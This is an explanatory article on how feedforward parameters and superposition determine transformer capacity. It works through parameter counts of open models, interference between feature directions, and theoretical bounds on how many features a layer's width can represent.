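# How feedforward parameters and superposition set the capacity of transformers

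## Transformers, feedforward layers and what capacity means

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of items, most often pieces of text, into predictions about that sequence. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and almost every large language model since has used some version of it. A transformer's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. More than two thirds of them are in the feedforward layers, according to Beckmann and Queloz (2025) in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

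How much feedforward layers can hold depends on what one counts as an item and on superposition, in which a network can use a group of neurons for far more items than there are neurons in the group.

### One token through a transformer block

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For the token "bridge" in a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge, the model looks up a vector, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width. The original transformer had *d* = 512, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a range from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. At this stage the vector would be the same if "bridge" meant a dental bridge, apart from a signal that marks the token's position.

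The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feedforward layer. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so the vector at any point equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays unless a later layer adds its negative, and they saw hints that some neurons do this. In current models, a normalisation step rescales the input to each layer (the 2017 design normalised after each addition instead). The formulas below leave this step out.

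Attention moves information between tokens. The layer computes a query vector from the stream of "bridge", and a key vector and a value vector from the stream of each token up to and including "bridge". It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the keys of "Golden" and "Gate" have much larger dot products with the query than the other keys do, most of what attention adds to the stream of "bridge" comes from those two tokens. Each layer runs several of these mechanisms, called heads, in parallel. The original transformer had eight per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers.

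The feedforward layer processes each token's stream separately. According to Beckmann and Queloz, it does two things to the stream of "bridge". It combines the information that attention brought in, so that "Golden Gate" and "bridge" are represented as one particular bridge, and it adds associated information from its weights, such as the city where the bridge stands. After the last block, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

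The residual stream has few coordinates relative to the number of neurons that communicate through it. A feedforward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, there are 100 neurons per coordinate in the earlier layers and another 100 in the later layers, and the earlier neurons can affect the later ones only through the stream.

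### The feedforward layer as a formula

The plain feedforward layer multiplies by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix:

FFN(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the token's vector of *d* numbers. W₁ has *m* rows and *d* columns, so it produces *m* numbers, one for each hidden neuron. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. W₂ has *d* rows and *m* columns, so it produces *d* numbers again, the width of the stream. The vectors b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets, which many later models omit. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives *m* = 4*d* as the typical choice. The original transformer used this ratio, with 2,048 hidden neurons for a width of 512. The layer applies the same weights to every token, but each block has its own set.

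Each neuron has one row of W₁ and one column of W₂. Its activation is the dot product of the row and the input, plus the offset, or 0 if that sum is negative. The layer multiplies the column by this activation and adds the result to the stream. The layer's output is the sum of these *m* contributions plus b₂. Without the ReLU, the two matrices would multiply out to a single matrix with *d* rows and *d* columns, and hidden neurons beyond the first *d* would not let the layer compute anything more.

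Most recent models use a gated form. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several versions, of which the most common today is SwiGLU:

FFN(x) = W₂ · (Swish(Gx) ⊙ W₁x)

The extra matrix G has the same shape as W₁. Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies a number z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden neuron now computes two values from the input, and one scales the other. Because the layer has three matrices instead of two, Shazeer cut *m* by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 at a width of 768, to keep the number of weights the same. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Google's Gemma uses a slightly different gate function, GELU, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026).

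### Loss, bits and growth rates

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. At each position the model gives some probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is −log *p*, averaged over many positions. The loss at a position is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. The average cannot fall to zero because the next word of a text is not always predictable. The part that no model can remove is called the irreducible loss.

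The loss is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the model gave a token probability 1/8, the loss on that token is 3 bits. Papers more often use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

In Shazeer's comparison, the plain ReLU layer reached a loss of 1.677 on held-out text and SwiGLU reached 1.636, with equal numbers of parameters and equal computation. If the losses are in nats, they correspond to choosing among about 5.3 and 5.1 equally likely tokens. The task was to fill in deleted stretches of text, so these losses are not directly comparable with next-token losses. Shazeer ran each full-length experiment only once, but repeated shorter runs differed from one another by 0.01 or less, so the gap of 0.041 is unlikely to be chance. He had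 no explanation for the gain.

Bits also measure how much a model has stored. If a model can pick out the right capital for a country from 200 equally likely candidates, it has stored a little under 8 bits about that country, because 2⁸ is 256. A model's bits per parameter is the total information it has stored divided by its number of parameters.

Results about capacity usually state how fast one quantity grows with another. Two quantities grow in proportion when doubling one doubles the other. If a quantity grows with the square of another, doubling the second multiplies the first by four. Logarithmic growth is far slower. Doubling a number adds only 1 to its base-2 logarithm, so the logarithm of one million is about 20 and that of two million is about 21. O(*f*) means "at most in proportion to *f*", and Ω(*f*) means "at least in proportion to *f*". Both notations describe growth once the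 numbers are large, and both ignore constant multipliers.

A statement that holds "up to logarithmic factors" also ignores multiplication by a logarithm or a fixed power of one. This is usually harmless when comparing growth rates but can be badly misleading about actual sizes. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a construction whose number of neurons grows only with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. For a million features, that power is about 25 billion.

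### Features, sparsity and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, with a value for how strongly the property is present. Beckmann and Queloz describe one that researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It is active when the input is about the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in pictures or in text in many languages. Features are harder to define strictly, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Counting any function of the input as a feature includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", while counting only properties that people understand excludes any that a network represents but people don't understand. They loosely settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

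Features are sparse when only a few are active on any one input. A passage about the Eiffel Tower seldom involves quantum physics, so a model with features for both will rarely use them together. If *n* is the total number of features and *k* is the number active at once, sparsity means that *k* is much smaller than *n*. Some theoretical papers treat *k* as a hard limit, while others, such as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), use the average number of active features.

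Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions. A hotel bell board with ten lamps is a rough analogy. With one lamp per room, the board serves ten rooms. If each room lights a different pair of lamps, it serves 45, the number of pairs ten lamps can form. This works as long as guests ring one at a time. If two guests ring together and four lamps light up, three different pairs of rooms could have lit them, and the porter cannot tell which is right. Such errors, in which other features disturb the reading of one, are called interference. Sparsity makes them rare, and a nonlinear function such as ReLU can remove many of the small ones.

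Shi and colleagues count features as being in superposition only if some method can read their values back to a stated accuracy. If every feature activated every neuron in the same way, for example, the features would not qualify, because their values could not be recovered separately. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated features, but Shi and colleagues warn that this does not prove superposition, because it also happens in some networks with enough dimensions to give each feature its own. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition directly in small networks that they trained on artificial data, and they considered it very unclear how much of this result carries over to real models.

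### Four meanings of capacity

The capacity of a feedforward layer can mean several things, and their values differ by orders of magnitude. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that papers have called capacity. Five concern the features a layer can represent, one concerns the features it can compute, and one is the number of distinct messages a vector of activations can carry. Researchers who study language models also use the word for how much the weights store, measured in facts or bits.

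Representing features means holding their values so that a later step can read them back. How many features a layer can represent depends on its number of dimensions, how many features are active at once, and how they are read. When only a few are active, a layer can represent far more features than it has dimensions. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, note that representing *n* features can take as few as O(log *n*) neurons.

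Computing features means producing new features from existing ones, such as a feature that is active only when two others are both active. The number of parameters limits how many features a network can compute. Adler and Shavit proved that, for a broad class of such tasks, computing *n* features takes at least on the order of *n* log *n* parameters and √(*n* log *n*) neurons. Ignoring constants, a million features would take about 20 million parameters and 4,500 neurons. Only representing that many features might take about 20 neurons. The bound applies to a network design that must be able to carry out any task in a given family, and Shi and colleagues stress that a particular task may need far fewer parameters and neurons.

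A fact is a stored association between two vectors, a key and a value, such as a country and its capital. Features exist only in the activations for one input, whereas facts remain in the weights whether or not they are relevant to the current input. Parameters also limit the number of facts a layer can store, because each collection of facts needs a different setting of the weights. If a layer must be able to store any one of 2ᴮ different collections, its weights must have at least 2ᴮ possible settings, which requires at least *B* bits.

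The last meaning of capacity is the total number of bits stored in the model's weights, including facts, grammar, memorised passages and everything else learned in training. The limit is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits each can hold. A model with *N* 16-bit parameters can therefore hold at most 16*N* bits, though training may leave it far below that limit. This total differs from the message count in the survey by Shi and colleagues, which is also measured in bits but describes a single vector. If each of a vector's 512 coordinates can take 256 distinguishable values, the vector carries at most 512 × 8 = 4,096 bits, however many parameters the model has.

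## How feedforward parameters grow with a model's width

Doubling a model's width doubles the number of coordinates in each token's vector and at most doubles the number of bits the vector can carry. It usually quadruples the number of weights in each feedforward layer, because both dimensions of the layer's matrices double.

### The weights in one block

The plain layer's two matrices have *dm* weights each, or 2*dm* in total. With the usual *m* = 4*d*, that is 8*d*². The offsets b₁ and b₂ add only 5*d* parameters. At a width of 4,096, that is 20,480 offsets compared with 134 million weights, so most counts leave the offsets out.

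A gated layer has a third matrix of the same size, so it has 3*dm* weights. Setting *m* = 8*d*/3 brings the total back to 8*d*². Shazeer reduced *m* by this rule, and his gated and ungated layers each had 4,718,592 weights.

Attention uses four matrices. Three compute the queries, keys and values, and the fourth converts the combined output of the heads back into a vector for the stream. In the standard design each matrix has *d* rows and *d* columns, however many heads share it, so attention has 4*d*² weights. A whole block then has 12*d*² weights, two thirds of them in the feedforward layer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this count to define the size of a model as 12*d*² times the number of blocks. This definition leaves out the embedding tables, which hold a vector of *d* numbers for each token in the vocabulary.

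In many current models, the feedforward share of a block is above two thirds. One reason is grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, so the key and value matrices shrink. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, for example, has a width of 4,096, 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). Its key and value matrices are each a quarter of the standard size, which leaves attention with 2.5*d*² weights. Its gated feedforward layer has 12,288 hidden neurons, or 3*d*, and so 9*d*² weights, which is 78% of the block. With 36 such blocks and two embedding tables for a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, the total comes to 8.19 billion parameters, which matches the model's published size.

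Designers have also built gated layers with more than 8*d*² weights. *Deep Kernel Fusion for Transformers* (2026) puts *m* at 3.5 to 4 times *d* in modern models, which gives 10.5*d*² to 12*d*² weights. In a mixture of experts, the feedforward share of a block's weights is even larger, because each expert has its own three matrices while attention stays the same size. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (Liew, Shinzato and Dong, 2026) gives the number of weights in such a block as *d*²(4 + 3*E*/*g*), where *E* is the number of experts and *g* is the width divided by the number of hidden neurons in one expert.

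The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two more departures from the standard count in Google's Gemma 4 family. In the larger models, some attention layers also use the keys as values, so they need no value matrix. The smallest model, E2B, has 1.87 billion weights in its matrix multiplications and another 2.34 billion in extra embedding tables for individual blocks. Feedforward layers therefore hold less than half of E2B's weights, whatever their share of each block.

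### Doubling the width

A plain layer with *d* = 4,096 and *m* = 16,384 has 8 × 4,096² weights, or about 134 million. Doubling both dimensions, to *d* = 8,192 and *m* = 32,768, gives about 537 million weights, four times as many. The larger layer has twice as many neurons, and each neuron has twice as many weights because it reads from and writes to 8,192 coordinates instead of 4,096.

The layer's inputs and outputs only doubled, from 4,096 numbers to 8,192. The number of weights per input coordinate is 8*d*, so it also doubled, from 32,768 to 65,536. Because this ratio grows with width, a wide layer has room to store much more than it can take in or put out for any one token.

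A layer with more weights takes more computation to run. Kaplan and colleagues count about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition, so the narrower layer needs about 268 million operations per token and the wider one about 1.07 billion.

A model's total parameter count grows a little more slowly than the square of its width because of its embedding tables. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) includes three models with 16 blocks each and widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. They have 371 million, 1.28 billion and 4.71 billion parameters, so the first doubling of the width multiplied the total by 3.4 and the second by 3.7. These totals are consistent with the narrowest model having 268 million parameters that quadruple at each doubling and 103 million that only double, as embedding tables do. The parameters that only double make up 28% of the narrowest model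 and 9% of the widest.

### Three ways to add weights

Designers can add feedforward weights by widening the residual stream, adding hidden neurons to each feedforward layer, or adding blocks. Suppose they want to quadruple the feedforward weights of a model with 32 blocks, standard attention and plain feedforward layers.

| | Width *d* | Neurons per layer *m* | Blocks | Feedforward weights | Attention weights | Neurons in all layers |
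|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 2.1 billion | 524,288 |
| Wider stream | 8,192 | 32,768 | 32 | 17.2 billion | 8.6 billion | 1,048,576 |
| More neurons per layer | 4,096 | 65,536 | 32 | 17.2 billion | 2.1 billion | 2,097,152 |
| More blocks | 4,096 | 16,384 | 128 | 17.2 billion | 8.6 billion | 2,097,152 |

Doubling the residual stream's width *d* quadruples the number of feedforward weights if the hidden width *m* grows with it to stay at 4*d*. If *m* stayed at 16,384, the number of weights would only double.

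The number of feedforward weights grows linearly with the number of hidden neurons. Each new neuron adds 2*d* weights, or 8,192 at this width. Quadrupling the feedforward weights this way takes four times as many neurons and leaves the stream between layers at the same width. Attention gains no weights, so the feedforward share of a block's weights rises from 67% to 89%.

The number of weights also grows linearly with the number of blocks, since each block adds 12*d*² weights, about 201 million here. The layers keep their shape, but the model has to run 128 blocks in sequence instead of 32.

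### More weights without more storage

*Memory 2* (Ziming Liu, 2026) shows that a network's parameters can grow with the square of its hidden width while the amount it memorises does not. Liu trained small feedforward networks, without attention, to memorise random labels. Each input was a list of 10 random numbers, and each label was one of 10 possibilities. The inputs gave no hint of their labels, so a network could beat guessing only by memorising. To measure how many bits a network had memorised, Liu subtracted its final loss from the loss from guessing, converted the difference to bits, and multiplied it by the number of examples.

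Liu first used a network with one layer of hidden neurons, like a transformer's feedforward layer. The number of bits it memorised grew in proportion to its number of parameters. He then tested a three-layer network, which has two layers of *W* hidden neurons each, joined by *W*² weights. He again kept the input at 10 numbers and increased only *W*. This network's memorised bits grew only in proportion to *W*, while its parameters grew much faster. With *W* = 100, it has 12,100 weights, including the final matrix that scores the labels. With *W* = 200, it has 44,100, or 3.6 times as many, but Liu's result implies that it memorises only about twice as much.

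The parameters grow so fast because of the matrix between the two hidden layers. Transformer feedforward layers have no such matrix, since each of their matrices has the residual stream on one side. The number of weights in these layers grows with the square of the width only because the input and the hidden layer widen together. Liu guesses that widening the input in his three-layer network would bring memorised bits back into proportion with parameters, but he hasn't tested this. He also hasn't run the experiment on full language models, whose inputs are much larger than the 10 numbers he used. The result is mainly a reason not to infer storage directly from a parameter count when only one dimension of a network has grown.

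### The shapes of open models

Published model shapes show how designers have combined the three ways of adding weights. All the models below are dense and use gated feedforward layers, so each of these layers has 3*dm* weights.

| Model | Width *d* | Neurons per layer *m* | *m*/*d* | Blocks | Feedforward weights per block | Feedforward share of block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 11,008 | 2.7 | 32 | 135 million | 67% |
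| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 12,288 | 3.0 | 36 | 151 million | 78% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 6,656 | 19,968 | 3.0 | 52 | 399 million | 82% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 5,120 | 27,648 | 5.4 | 64 | 425 million | over 80% |

OLMo is a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 7B model uses standard attention and has close to the textbook 12*d*² parameters per block. For the 32B model, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the number of blocks and hidden neurons from the configuration file. The next generation has the same two widths and largely identical hyperparameters, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

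The larger OLMo model has 6.3 times as many feedforward weights as the smaller one, but its stream is only 1.25 times as wide. Most of the increase comes from having 2.5 times as many hidden neurons in each layer and twice as many blocks. Widening the stream by the same amount while keeping *m*/*d* at 2.7 and adding no blocks would have increased the feedforward weights by a factor of only 1.6. The quadratic rule applies when a model keeps its proportions, and designers often change them.

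Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B has a wider stream than the larger OLMo model but fewer neurons per layer and fewer blocks. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the model's blocks contain about 25.16 billion parameters. By the 3*dm* count, 20.7 billion of these are in feedforward layers. Attention is small for the model's width because the 32 query heads produce 128 numbers each, or 4,096 in total, from a stream of 6,656, and there are only two key-value heads. Even with an extra gate in each layer, attention has about 1.9*d*² weights per block, less than half the standard amount.

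### Shape and loss at a fixed size

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that these differences in shape have little effect on the loss. They varied the number of blocks, heads or hidden neurons and adjusted the width to keep the parameter count fixed. The loss varied by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes. A model with 6 blocks and a width of 4,288 had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 blocks and a width of 1,600. Only models with fewer than two blocks, or with extreme ratios of depth to width, departed clearly from the trend.

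Even a few percent matters, because in the same paper's fit, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%. Lowering it by 3% takes nearly 50% more parameters. The dependence is also weak only when embedding tables are left out of the parameter count. When they are included, models with few blocks seem to do worse for their size, because the tables take up more of their parameters.

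Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer an explanation for why shape seems to matter so little. They fitted a formula to the losses of DeepMind's Chinchilla models and estimated that the best width is about 64 times the number of blocks. Width-to-block ratios from about 20 to 180 raise the reducible loss, the part above the irreducible loss, by less than 5%. All four models in the table above fall in this range, with ratios between 80 and 128. Kaplan and colleagues' 6-block model, at 715, is far outside it. Liew and colleagues similarly found that changing the ratio from 15 to 120 in small mixture-of-experts models changed the loss by about 1%.

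It is less settled how the best shape changes as models grow. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, compared 152 shapes at twelve sizes, from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. In their fit, the best number of blocks grows roughly with the 0.46 power of the parameter count and the best width with the 0.27 power, so depth should grow faster than width. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, reached the opposite conclusion from 30 models of 17 million to 7 billion parameters. They estimate that the best width and depth both grow as powers of training compute, with an exponent 2.8 times as large for width as for depth. One of their models, with 64 blocks and 6.38 billion parameters, had a loss 0.12 nats higher than another with 32 blocks and 6.86 billion. The shallower model was 7.5% larger, but by Kaplan and colleagues' fit that should lower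 the loss by only about half a percent, far too little to explain the gap.

Fahim and Karim's result is more relevant to current practice because they used larger models. Sun and colleagues worked with small models that read text byte by byte, did not tune training separately for each depth, and do not offer their result as a rule for large models. Both studies are still consistent with the broad flat region that Liu and Gore describe, since the best shape can shift while nearby shapes do almost as well.

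Two models with the same number of parameters and similar losses can have very different numbers of neurons. With standard proportions, a model with *N* parameters and width *d* has *N*/(3*d*) hidden neurons, so doubling the width and cutting the number of blocks to a quarter halves the number of neurons. Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, points out that if both models learn the same features, the wider one must fit twice as many features per neuron.

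## How many features a layer can represent

The wider of Katta's two models must pack more features into the same neurons. Such packing is useful only if later layers can still read the features separately. The number of features that a vector of *d* numbers can hold therefore depends on how much the features interfere with one another. The vector can be a token's residual stream or the hidden neurons of a feedforward layer, in which case *m* replaces *d*.

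### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of *n* artificial feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to *d* numbers, with *d* smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column *i* of W is the direction wᵢ that represents feature *i* in the smaller space. Row *i* of Wᵀ is also wᵢ, so the network reads feature *i* by taking the dot product of h with wᵢ. The offsets b and the ReLU can then remove small errors. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on features the experimenters designated as important.

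Without the ReLU, the network learns the *d* most important features and drops the rest, but with it, the number of features represented and their arrangement depend on sparsity. In a network with five features and two dimensions, when every feature was always active, the network represented two features at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A larger version, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, represented two features per dimension over a wide range of sparsity, again in opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these neat shapes are partly specific to the toy model.

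### Two features on one axis

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Shi and colleagues analyze it for features f₁ and f₂, each independently on (1) with probability *p* and otherwise off (0). The network stores the single number h = f₁ − f₂, then reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h).

If only the first feature is on, h is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0, which is correct. The readings are also correct if only the second is on or if both are off. If both are on, h is 0, so both readings are 0 instead of 1. This happens with probability *p*² and gives a squared error of 1 on each feature, so the expected total squared error is 2*p*².

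The network could instead store only the first feature and always output 0 for the second, which gives an expected error of *p*. At *p* = 0.05, that error is 0.05, compared with 0.005 when both features share the axis. Sharing the axis has the lower error whenever *p* is below one half. If the network output the second feature's average value, 0.05, instead of 0, the error from dropping that feature would only fall to 0.0475.

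The ReLU is essential here. However rare the features are, the best linear readout of h explains only half the variance of each one, because it responds to the wrong feature as strongly as to the right one. The ReLU readout explains a fraction 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of the variance, which is about 95% at *p* = 0.05.

### Three features in a plane

Three features can be represented by unit vectors 120° apart in a plane, so that the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only one feature is active, with a positive value *t*, the dot products of the activation with the three vectors are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. The ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zero, which leaves the exact value of each feature.

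If two features are active with value 1, each reading is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so the network outputs half the true value for both features. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and h is zero, as it is when no feature is active. No readout of h, however complex, can distinguish these two inputs.

### Signal and interference

In general, a dot product with direction wᵢ gives

reading of feature *i* = (wᵢ · wᵢ) fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ,

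where the sum covers every feature *j* other than *i*. The first term is the signal. If the directions have length 1, it equals fᵢ. The sum is the interference, and only active features contribute to it.

Random directions give a useful estimate of the interference. Suppose each direction consists of *d* numbers, each randomly +1/√*d* or −1/√*d*. The dot product of two such directions is a sum of *d* terms of size 1/*d* with random signs. These terms mostly cancel, so the sum is typically √*d* times the size of one term, or 1/√*d*. With *k* active features of value 1, the interference is a sum of *k* of these dot products, also with random signs, so it is typically √(*k*/*d*). For *d* = 4,096 and *k* = 40, the interference is about 0.1, compared with a signal of 1.

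A simple readout could count a feature as active if its reading is above 0.5. If noise of 0.1 follows a bell curve, it would exceed that threshold for about 2 in 10 million inactive features. A model with a million features would then make about one false detection every five inputs. With 400 active features, the noise rises to 0.31, and the same readout would falsely detect about 55,000 features on every input.

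Small errors also add up if nothing removes them. With 40 active features out of a million, the squared signal totals 40, while the squared noise on the inactive features totals about 9,800. Choosing different reading directions helps, but not enough. Shi and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, any linear readout leaves at least a fraction (*n* − *d*)/*n* of their total variance unexplained. This fraction is one half for two features on one axis, as above, and 99.6% for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. A threshold removes nearly all of this error because almost all of it comes from small readings that should be zero.

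### The least possible overlap

Training need not leave directions random, but it cannot reduce their overlap very far. For any *n* directions of length 1 in *d* dimensions, the largest overlap between two of them is at least

√((*n* − *d*) / (*d*(*n* − 1))).

The Welch bound is a lower limit on the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in a set. For three directions in a plane, the bound is √(1/4) = 1/2, so spacing them 120° apart is the best possible arrangement. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.0156, almost exactly 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions.

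The proof uses the table of all *n*² dot products between the directions. The table's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches space along particular axes, sum to *n*, and at most *d* of them are nonzero. Their squares therefore sum to at least *n*²/*d*, which is also the smallest possible sum of the squared dot products. Subtracting the *n* squared products of directions with themselves leaves at least *n*(*n* − *d*)/*d* for the squared overlaps.

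The same calculation sets a minimum for the average squared overlap as well as the largest one. When *n* is much larger than *d*, random directions already come close to the minimum average. Training can still improve on random directions by affecting which features overlap. In the toy model, it tended to give opposite directions to features that never occur together, whose overlap does little harm, and perpendicular directions to features that often occur together.

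### Exponentially many directions

Only *d* directions can be exactly perpendicular in *d* dimensions. If small overlaps are acceptable, the number can grow exponentially with *d*, because large overlaps between random directions are rare. The probability that two random directions overlap by more than ε is at most 2exp(−*d*ε²/2), and there are about *n*²/2 pairs among *n* directions. If *n*² exp(−*d*ε²/2) is below 1, some set of *n* directions has no overlap larger than ε, so *n* can be as large as exp(*d*ε²/4).

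With ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 28,000 directions for *d* = 4,096 and about 780 million for *d* = 8,192, since doubling the width squares the number. The formula is closely related to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result that, for a fixed tolerance, any *n* points can be mapped into a number of dimensions proportional to log *n* with almost no change in the distances between them.

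The count of directions overstates how many features a layer can use at once. The overlap between any two features is limited to 0.1, but interference adds up across all the active features. In the worst case, ten active features that each overlap with an inactive feature by 0.1 produce a reading of 1 for that feature, the same as if it were active.

Finite numerical precision also limits how many bits a vector can carry, but this limit is loose when features are sparse. Specifying which 40 of a million features are active takes about 640 bits, and a vector with 4,096 coordinates can carry 4,096 bits even if each coordinate takes only two values. Interference is a tighter limit on how precisely a feature's value can be read. With noise of 0.1, a readout can easily distinguish a feature at 0 from one at 1, but not one at 0.6 from one at 0.7.

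### How the readout changes the required width

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how wide a layer must be if a single linear readout has to work on every input with at most *k* active features. Their construction keeps every overlap below ε/*k*, so *k* overlaps add up to less than ε even if they all have the same sign. Random directions achieve this for *n* features when the width is on the order of *k*² log *n*/ε². For a fixed *k*, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the width, but doubling *k* requires about four times the width.

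They also proved that no linear readout can do much better, even if it reads features along different directions from those that represent them. The required width still grows at least as fast as *k*² log(*n*/*k*)/log *k*. The proof uses an earlier theorem, which implies that if the width is too small, any large enough group of features contains a pair with interference above ε/*k*. A counting argument then shows that some feature receives this much interference from at least 2*k* others. At least *k* of these push its reading in the same direction, so an input that activates only *k* of those features produces an error above ε.

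Adding an offset and a ReLU to the readout does not change this growth rate. Both operations preserve the order of the readings, so if a linear reading is higher on an input without the feature than on one with it, the ReLU cannot correct the mistake. This is consistent with the example of two features on one axis, where the ReLU gives much more accurate values when one feature is active but fails when both are.

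A more elaborate readout needs far less width. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, recovers sparse signals from few measurements. It searches for the feature values with the smallest total magnitude that could have produced the observed vector. With suitable feature directions, this search exactly recovers every input with up to *k* active features at a width proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*). A transformer's feedforward layer doesn't carry out such a search in one step, but theoretical work shows that transformers can implement similar procedures over several steps, according to Vompa's *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026).

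Vompa also shows that a linear readout needs much less width if it may fail occasionally. For random directions and any particular set of *k* active features, all the readings are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

*d* ≥ (2*k*/ε²) ln(2*n*/δ),

leaving aside noise from other sources. The width now grows in proportion to *k*, as the estimate √(*k*/*d*) suggests. Vompa's simulations, with 2 to 24 active features in 64 to 512 dimensions, support the bell-curve estimate. It came close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare.

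The table compares these requirements for 40 active features out of a million. The linear readouts have to keep every error below 0.5, and the widths come from putting these numbers into the formulas.

| Readout | Where it must succeed | Growth of width | Width for *k* = 40, *n* = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map, random directions | Any particular active set, with 99% probability | *k* log *n* | About 6,100 is enough |
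| One linear map | Every input with up to *k* active features | About *k*² log *n* | About 354,000 is enough with random directions |
| Sparse optimisation | Every input with up to *k* active features | *k* log(*n*/*k*) | About 405 times a constant |

The 354,000 dimensions are more than a third of the number of features, and far more than the width of any model described so far. But a language model doesn't need to read every possible combination of 40 features correctly, since most never occur in text, so the linear requirement for typical inputs is probably more relevant. Its width of 6,100 is a safe value rather than a minimum, and the bell-curve estimate already gives few errors at 4,096. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for the toy model's ReLU readout. With suitable directions and randomly chosen active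 features, the readout can identify the active set with high probability when *k* is up to the order of *d*/log *n*.

These guarantees apply to random or specially designed directions. In a trained model, the directions of features that often occur together may overlap more or less than random ones, which would change the interference.

### Near-perpendicular directions in open models

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into the residual streams of real models. The directions of the models' features are mostly unknown, so Guha used token embeddings instead. For 45 open models, Guha calculated the cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) of every pair of embeddings. In many of the models, most pairs have similarities near zero, while related tokens such as "cat" and "cats" have much higher similarities.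 Guha took the mean similarity plus two standard deviations as ε, the overlap allowed between unrelated directions in a model.

The models fell into two groups. In 14 models, all with widths of 3,584 or less, ε was between 0.20 and 1.00, so their embeddings were not close to perpendicular. Nearly all of these 14 use the same table to embed tokens and to score the next token, which may partly explain the high ε. In the other 31, with widths from 2,048 to 16,384, ε was between 0.04 and 0.10.

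To turn ε into a number of directions, Guha took sets of 2,000 to 32,000 random vectors in up to 4,096 dimensions and adjusted them to make their largest overlap as small as possible. The results fit the formula *n* = *d* · exp(*d*ε²/1.293) with an average error of about 8%. A version with four fitted constants reduced the error to about 5%, and Guha used it for the final estimates:

| Model | Width *d* | Measured ε | Estimated directions |
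|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 460,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 40 million |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 0.060 | 15 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 44 million |
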